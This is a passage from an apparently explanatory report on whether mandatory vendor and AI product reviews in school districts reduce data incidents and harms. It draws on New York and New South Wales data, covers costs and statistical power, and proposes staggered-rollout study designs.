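| New York City's AI governance, 2026 | Voluntary assessments, no finished approval requirements | Paperwork |
| Canada's impact assessments | A risk score for each system | Paperwork |
| Surveillance ordinances | Councils approved systems their advisers opposed | Public decisions |
| Johnson and colleagues' interviews | One refusal, and many failed reviews that didn't stop a purchase | Products refused |
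| New South Wales catalogue | 326 of 1,019 products rated "do not use" | Products refused, though some schools used them |
| ST4S, to 2022 | More than a third of about 200 products had to improve | Products changed |
| Jin and colleagues' app tests | 84% of 200 recommended apps sent out data at launch | Risky behaviour, without a comparison group |

On this evidence, reviews with real authority probably improve how products handle data. The evidence that they reduce wrong advice, false accusations or harmful chatbot replies is much weaker, because most of the reviews above didn't test for these problems.

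### Why incident counts rise

New York's schools must report any breach of student or staff data to the state within 10 calendar days of discovering it or hearing about it from a vendor (NYSSBA's *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect* (2025)). State law also requires vendors' contracts to include privacy and security terms. The New York State Education Department received 44 reports in 2020 and 384 in 2024, and Newsday puts the 2025 figure at 662.

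The number of incident reports in New York nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean the contracts aren't working, because the number depends on how many incidents people notice and report as well as on how many happen. In 2023, 113 school districts and other education bodies filed reports, according to the New York State Education Department's *2023 Data Privacy and Security Annual Report* (2024). In 2024, only 100 did. New York has about 700 school districts, so most of them reported nothing in either year. Some of those districts surely had no incidents, and others probably didn't look for them.

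New South Wales had a similar rise. Its education department recorded 517 cyber security incidents affecting student information over three years. The number grew by 89% in 2024 and 161% in 2025, which implies about 66 incidents in 2023 and about 326 in 2025. The department attributes the rise to monitoring more systems with better tools. A district that introduces mandatory reviews and better monitoring in the same year should therefore expect recorded incidents to rise at first.

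Many of these incidents also don't involve a vendor. In New York, about 200 of the 384 reports in 2024 came from human error in schools, and 152 involved contractors. One school used paper student records to mulch its plants. If product reviews had halved the contractor incidents, the total would have fallen by only 20%, to 308. In New South Wales, human error caused 83% of the suspected breaches that the department investigated in 2024–25.

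The dates are unreliable as well. Of 141 incidents in New York City's schools between 2023 and 2025, officials reported 48% to the state late, and Government Technology found that notification delays ranged from one day to 460. A breach from one school year could therefore appear in the next year's figures.

### How a gate can fail to help

Reviewers may be unable to refuse a product that schools depend on, even if they have the right to. The New South Wales department found that one of the most widely used school administration systems kept inadequate logs. The vendor also hadn't certified that it deleted data after schools left. Both problems were inconsistent with the vendor's contract. The department told schools to limit the information they put into the system, but schools couldn't operate without it. The auditors saw no evidence of how the department was resolving the problems with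 the vendor.

Mandatory reviews also do nothing about tools that nobody submits. In a survey of educators, *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), 167 participants had uninstalled an app after it did something they thought invaded privacy or threatened security. Only two gave a warning from administrators as the reason. These teachers were in effect doing their own reviews, but only after the app could already have collected data.

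Products change after approval. The New South Wales department uses Microsoft 365 as a core platform under a central contract, yet a Microsoft Teams feature that could collect students' voice and facial data went live without the department's knowledge. The department requires marketplace vendors to give notice before they add AI that may affect student data, but its purchasing processes don't include systematic checks for AI. Some schools discovered AI features in their software only when a vendor announced them or a colleague noticed them.

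Mandatory reviews can also become box-ticking. In 2025 the New South Wales department asked principals to confirm that only the right staff had access to its systems. By the end of the first round, 601 of 2,247 schools had reviewed every member of staff and 838 had reviewed nobody. The department didn't systematically check the answers it received. This exercise covered staff accounts rather than products, but a mandatory AI form that principals fill in themselves could easily be skipped or left unchecked too.

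### What reviews cost

Opponents of mandatory reviews mostly complain about delay, and the New South Wales auditors partly agree with them. The department has a backlog of AI assessments because it lacks staff. The auditors warn that assessments can take so long that schools may not bother to request them. They give no average waiting time and no count of schools that gave up, so the warning is plausible but unproven.

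The staff time that reviews take is easier to see than their effect on safety. James Richroath, who runs technology for the Patchogue-Medford district on Long Island, told Newsday that getting vendors to sign contracts every year is "just a lot on the district's plate". He also doubted that vendors do what the contracts require. He wants the state to publish a list of vetted products, which would shift the work to the state.

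The New South Wales department estimates it spends at least A$35 million a year on security, privacy and records, or about A$45 per student. Product reviews are only part of that, and the figure excludes schools' own spending. Sharing the work reduces the cost. The ST4S manager said vendors' costs had fallen because one national assessment replaced several local ones.

Surveillance ordinances have had delays too. San Diego's law also covered technology the city already used, which came to hundreds of items, and the council had to extend the deadline for reviewing them.

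The hardest drawback of mandatory reviews to measure is the loss of benefits while people wait. If a tool doesn't work, a year's delay does no harm and may save money. Opponents who count every delayed product as a loss assume the products are good, which is partly what the review is meant to check.

### Why proof is hard

Serious incidents are rare, so a study needs a great many districts to detect a change. Suppose 2% of districts without a review gate have a serious incident each year, and a gate would halve that to 1%. The usual formula for the number of districts needed in each group is

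n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing an effect that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, n is about 2,300. Those two groups would have about 46 and 23 incidents. With 100 districts in each group, the expected numbers would be two and one, which could easily come out the other way round by chance.

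| Rate without a gate | Rate with a gate | Districts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |

If reviews prevented only a quarter of serious incidents, even a study of all of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States could not reliably detect the effect in a single year. A study could run longer, but New York's 700 districts, split evenly into two groups, would take between six and seven years to supply 2,300 district-years per group. By then the AI products would be quite different.

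The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but vendor breaches are not. Of the 152 contractor incidents that New York schools reported in 2024, 135 came from two breaches at different companies, both in 2023. Statistically, the 152 incidents are closer to 19 independent events. In 2025, most of the 221 reports of hacking and external breaches concerned PowerSchool.

Comparing districts with and without mandatory reviews can understate the benefit of reviews. If a vendor fixes its product to pass one district's review, districts without reviews get the improved product as well. The two groups then have similar numbers of incidents, and a researcher may conclude that the review had no effect when it helped both. Districts with reviews also tend to have more IT staff, who notice more incidents.

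### A study that could work

A state could avoid several of these problems by introducing reviews in stages. Few states could review products for every district at once, so some districts would have to wait anyway. The state could choose the order by lottery, with 200 districts starting in the first year and another 200 a year later. During the first year, it could compare the districts that have reviews with those still waiting. A lottery is better than asking for volunteers, who would probably be the districts that were already careful.

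American states adopted laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%.

With only 400 districts, the study would need a more common outcome than a serious breach. Testers could log in to each district's student accounts, try the AI tools they find there, and send 50 scripted messages, some in the voice of a distressed child. They shouldn't know which group the district is in. If 20% of districts without reviews had a tool that failed badly, and reviews halved that, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours per district, testing once before the reviews begin and once after would take 1,600 hours, a little less than a year's work for one person.

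Three other measures would capture the costs and the displaced use:

- an anonymous survey of staff and students about unapproved tools, before and after
- the number of days between a request and an answer
- contractor incidents from the state's mandatory reports, counted once per vendor breach

New York already collects the last of these, though its reports cover personal data, not wrong answers or false accusations. New York City's planned Office of Algorithmic Accountability might eventually help with those, because it is supposed to take complaints from the public about the city's algorithmic tools. The office was due by June 2026, but in August City & State reported only that the city had budgeted for six positions and said the work was moving ahead.

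New South Wales may already have a natural experiment. Schools have to move to marketplace apps when their old subscriptions expire, and the expiry dates vary for reasons mostly unrelated to safety. If the department started recording which apps schools use, it could compare schools whose subscriptions ended early with those whose subscriptions ended late. Schools in neighbouring Victoria must apply a risk assessment policy before they buy, renew or use software, according to *Helping Schools Make Safer Software Choices*. But comparing the two states would give weaker evidence because they differ in too many other ways.

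None of these designs would detect the rarest harms, such as a suicide after a chatbot's reply. Investigators would have to examine each of those cases and judge whether a review could have caught the problem. Ontario's privacy commissioner did similar work on the PowerSchool breach, tracing it to a support portal without multi-factor authentication.
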